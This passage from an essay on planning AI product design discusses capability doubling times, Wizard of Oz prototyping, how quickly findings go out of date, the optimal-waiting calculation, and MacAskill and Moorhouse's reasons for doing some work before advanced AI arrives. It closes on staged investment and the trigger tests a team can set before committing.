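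All these teams planned only a short way ahead, which makes the exponential premise much safer. Suppose a team can't tell whether AI's time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months or every seven. Six months ahead, the first rate gives 3.2-fold growth and the second gives 1.8-fold. Five years ahead, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 250.

Faster progress has therefore shortened these teams' plans. In 1968, Alan Kay looked about ten years ahead, or five to ten doublings of chip density. Jenny Wen, who leads design for Claude, has said that design visions used to cover two, five or even ten years and now cover three to six months, which is at most one or two doublings in AI capabilities.

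The success stories are also a biased sample, because founders whose bet failed are seldom interviewed about it. One bet that failed publicly was Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant that went on sale in 2024. Reviewers found its answers slow and often wrong. Models improved quickly over the following year, but the company sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025 and the devices stopped working. Better models would not have fixed the pin's poor battery life. Anthropic's teams also have an advantage few others share. According to Double Diamond's *Jenny Wen*, her designers regularly receive snapshots of new model capabilities, so some of their apparent foresight comes from early access.

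### A person in place of the model

The researchers who built the Alto could pay a high price for memory that would later be cheap. Designers can't buy next year's AI model, but they can imitate it with a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person supplies the ability that the computer lacks. In an example from doc.surf's *Wizard of Oz experiment*, a participant talks to a speech interface, and the "wizard" in another room types the words into the computer. Some researchers tell participants about the wizard, and others keep it secret so that people behave naturally.

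*Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal used it to test an airline ticket kiosk. In 1983 Gould and colleagues studied a "listening typewriter", long before computers could take dictation reliably. Kelley named the method the same year, while simulating a calendar that understood ordinary English. Before anyone has built the technology, such a study can show designers what people ask for, how they phrase it and whether they want the product at all.

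Researchers learn much less from a Wizard of Oz study about how the real system will fail. The person playing the system misunderstands requests in different ways from a language model, and *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) concedes that even the best wizard "cannot perfectly proxy machine intelligence". Researchers can add mistakes on purpose, as in *Wizard of Errors* (2023), but they have to guess which mistakes a future model will make.

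The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. Suppose the future model will succeed on 80% of requests, and the wizard imitates this by failing at random one time in five. A participant who retries once after each failure will succeed on 96% of requests and reasonably conclude that retrying works. But METR's data suggest that agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. If every failure repeated, retrying would leave the success rate at 80%, and the study would have led the designers to add a useless "try again" button.

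The wizard's speed is another problem. A person can play an agent that answers a short question, but an agent with a 40-hour time horizon might do a week's work during a lunch break. Researchers would have to prepare that work in advance, which means deciding what participants will ask for. A human wizard also cannot reproduce Morris's gulf of evaluation, because the wizard's reasoning is human.

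Real models are now cheap enough to prototype with, so *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023) questions whether designers still need a person to simulate the system. A working model shows real errors, but only those of today's model. A person can still simulate abilities that no model has yet. Designers can also combine a working model with a human simulator, as in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025).

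Cherny describes applying more computation to a problem by running many agents on it, with another agent directing them. A team could pay for this today to imitate what one cheap agent may do next year, which makes it a rough equivalent of the Alto. The approach works only for tasks where extra computation helps.

### How long findings last

Nobody seems to have measured systematically how soon findings about a model expire. The teams' own accounts, along with METR's trial of AI coding tools, give some idea:

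| What people had built or found | Why it went out of date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|
| A selector in Claude's interface | A better model could make the choice itself | One month, by Wen's example |
| Any part of Claude Code | The team kept rewriting it | Under six months |
| AI slows experienced developers by 19% | Newer models | About a year |
| Doubt that users would understand "memory", "context" and "agents" | Users learned the words | About a year |

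Working methods can become outdated even faster. In *Trying the Software factory pattern*, Larson (2026) writes that he adopts a handful of effective new ways to work with AI, gets on with his job, and discovers a month later that he has missed four or five more.

The finding about people in the last row of the table became outdated as quickly as the finding about developers. Trust changed too. Double Diamond reports that Wen's team used to show the code Claude was running and gradually hid more of it as models improved and users trusted them more. Anything people have learned from experience with AI, including what to call things and when to worry, will probably change as they get more experience.

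Findings about what people can do should last longer. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues that older research on people and computers still applies because information overload and human biases haven't changed, "only magnified". For example, at 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes to read, whether an agent wrote it in an hour or a second, so a faster agent soon stops helping if someone has to read every word.

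Designers can also use these limits to judge when a trend matters. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), Butler Lampson, who had made the case for the Alto, writes that exponential growth has its greatest effect when it crosses a fixed human limit or makes something feasible for the first time. Digital cameras passed the resolution of the human eye, and storage grew until a whole music collection fitted in a pocket. After that, further doublings on the same measure matter much less to the user.

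Design teachers face the same question. In *New essay*, Jarrett Fuller describes a university project that usually ended with students designing an interface. This year's students instead built working AI agents for problems in public life, and struggled because they couldn't start by drawing screens. Fuller now finds "user experience", the standard approach of recent years, a little dated. But his students still had to make their systems understandable to the people who would use them.

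### When waiting pays

Some work may be better left until models improve. The waiting rule of Gottbrath and colleagues applies to any doubling time T. Waiting one more month is worthwhile as long as it shortens the job by more than a month. For a job that would take W months at today's speed, the best wait of t months is therefore the one that gives

W · 2^(−t/T) = T / ln 2

The left side is the time the job takes once it starts. After the best possible wait, every job takes 1.44 doubling times, whatever its original length. If W is smaller than that, the team should start now. The Arizona astronomers worked out that, under Moore's law, the best wait is a year for a calculation that would take 41.2 months if started immediately. It would then finish in 38 months, including the year of waiting.

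With AI's seven-month doubling time, the limit falls from the astronomers' 26 months to 10.1. If the trend holds, a team with a 24-month job should wait 8.7 months before starting. It would then finish at 18.8 months, just over five months sooner than if it had started immediately. The next table shows what happens if the team waits 8.7 months but is wrong about the rate.

| Actual doubling time | Finish after waiting 8.7 months | Finish after starting at once |
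|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13.2 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 18.8 months | 24 months |
| 14 months | 24.3 months | 24 months |
| Growth stops at the outset | 32.7 months | 24 months |

The plan works almost as well if the doubling time is twice as long as expected. If growth stops altogether, the team finishes 8.7 months late. If the only possibilities are that the seven-month trend continues or stops at once, waiting is better on average only if the chance of continuing is above 63%.

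But the seven months in this example come from METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure speed. When the horizon doubles, agents may take just as long over a two-hour task as before. Hiller (2026), in *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles*, treats growth in METR's task lengths as a 41-fold gain in capability, and a planner could easily mistake it for a gain in speed. Applying the waiting rule requires measuring how long the whole job takes with successive models, including the time people spend checking the results.

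The rule also assumes that the whole job speeds up. Suppose agents can speed up only eight of the 24 months, and the other 16 are needed to recruit, watch and talk to people. Only the eight months count towards the limit of 10.1, so waiting would never finish the job sooner.

Changing the order of the work may help more. If the team spends the first 16 months on the work that only people can do, and speed doubles every seven months, the remaining eight months of work will take about 1.6 months, and the project will end after about 17.6 months with no waiting. If growth stops, the project will end after 24 months, as it would have in the original order. Many projects can't use this order, because researchers need a prototype before they can watch people use it. But interviews, observation of current practice and study design can usually come first.

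### Work that cannot wait

The strongest case for postponing work is that better AI will make early effort worthless. *Simulations* remarks that records for the largest computer simulation never last long and usually have limited scientific impact. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI soon becomes much better at finding drugs, people who search by hand today will make a difference only until then.

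MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about the possibility that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They reject the view that people need only make a superintelligent AI safe and can then leave every other problem to it. They give several reasons why some work has to come first:

- Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. Someone might use an intermediate AI to seize power, and would then control the more advanced AI that came later.
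- Some opportunities close. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and rules made early can last. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years.
- Some work takes years even with excellent advice, such as negotiating a treaty or training the people who will have to make decisions.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the gains to a 20% chance of everything, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

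They add that early work, such as collecting good data in a field or defining its questions clearly, can let later AI models help sooner.

Their argument depends on AI improving quickly, but most of these reasons hold even without a century of progress in a decade. They also apply to a design team. Anyone who wants to know how people do a job without AI has to study it while they still work that way. METR has already had this problem, because some developers in its follow-up trial declined to do certain tasks without AI. Better AI agents also can't shorten a study of how people use a product over a year.

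A team that waits also loses influence. Wen's group had to decide whether to use words such as "memory" and "context" in Claude's interface or softer ones instead. Once millions of people have learned a convention, a later team with a better idea will have trouble changing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about the technical rules for AI agents, which they compare to the early protocols that shaped the internet.

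### Planning when the rate is unknown

A team that starts now still doesn't know how good the models will be when it finishes. It can limit its losses by spending in stages. Say the full product costs $1 million, a prototype costs $50,000, and there is an even chance that models will be good enough in time. Building everything now carries a 50% chance of losing $1 million, while building the prototype and waiting for the right model risks only $50,000.

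This caution can delay a launch. Bolt.new took three months to finish after the right model appeared, and a competitor that had built the whole product in advance could have launched at once. This supports the advice of Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, who told Lenny's Newsletter that teams should build products that don't fully work yet, so they are ready when the next model makes those products work. The advice is good for a company that can survive several failures.

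Staging is more attractive when prototypes are easier to build. Willison (2026), in *Don't "Trust the Process"*, notes that AI-assisted programming makes building the wrong thing much less wasteful. Yan describes how her team at Anthropic reshaped a product several times after building agents with it, and says several weeks of review on paper would never have revealed the same problems.

Designers can also make a product that suits several rates of progress. *Escaping Skeuomorphism* describes how video game developers bet on the hardware people will own in several years. They can let players turn graphical effects on or off, but can't easily scale the game's logic to a slower processor. In an AI product, the amount of supervision is the easiest part to adjust. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asks users to approve its plan for a long task. A product could ask for approval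 at every step if models improve slowly, or only at the end if they improve quickly.

The equivalent of game logic is harder to change later. It includes who is responsible for an agent's mistakes and which records the agent may open. Ramp's engineers told Anthropic that they give each agent only the access it needs and enforce this with fixed controls that work the same way whichever model is used. They also ask staff to tell an agent what they want done but not how to do it, so that instructions don't depend on how one model behaves.

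Both approaches work better if the team decides in advance what would make it change course. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a public "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also favour "if-then commitments", in which a company or government promises to act if a test gives a certain result, which places little burden on it if that result never comes.

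A product team can do the same with its own tasks. Cherny gives every new model a set of tests, and Sengottuvelu wants Ramp's people to keep the problems that one model can't solve and try them on the next. Ramp also reads records of individual runs to see where an agent went wrong, and relies less on overall benchmark scores.

The test needs enough tasks that a weaker model is unlikely to pass by chance. Suppose a team will launch when a model succeeds at 90% of them. A model whose true success rate is 80% has a 38% chance of passing at least nine tasks out of ten, but only a 5% chance of passing at least 45 out of 50. The team also needs a date for giving up. If its product requires three more doublings of the time horizon, they would take 11 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one. A team still waiting after two years should stop basing its plans on either rate.

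The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to build the product. If building takes six months and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the team should start when the horizon is a little over half of what the product needs. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the team should start at about a third. The team still has to estimate the growth rate, but only for the next six months.
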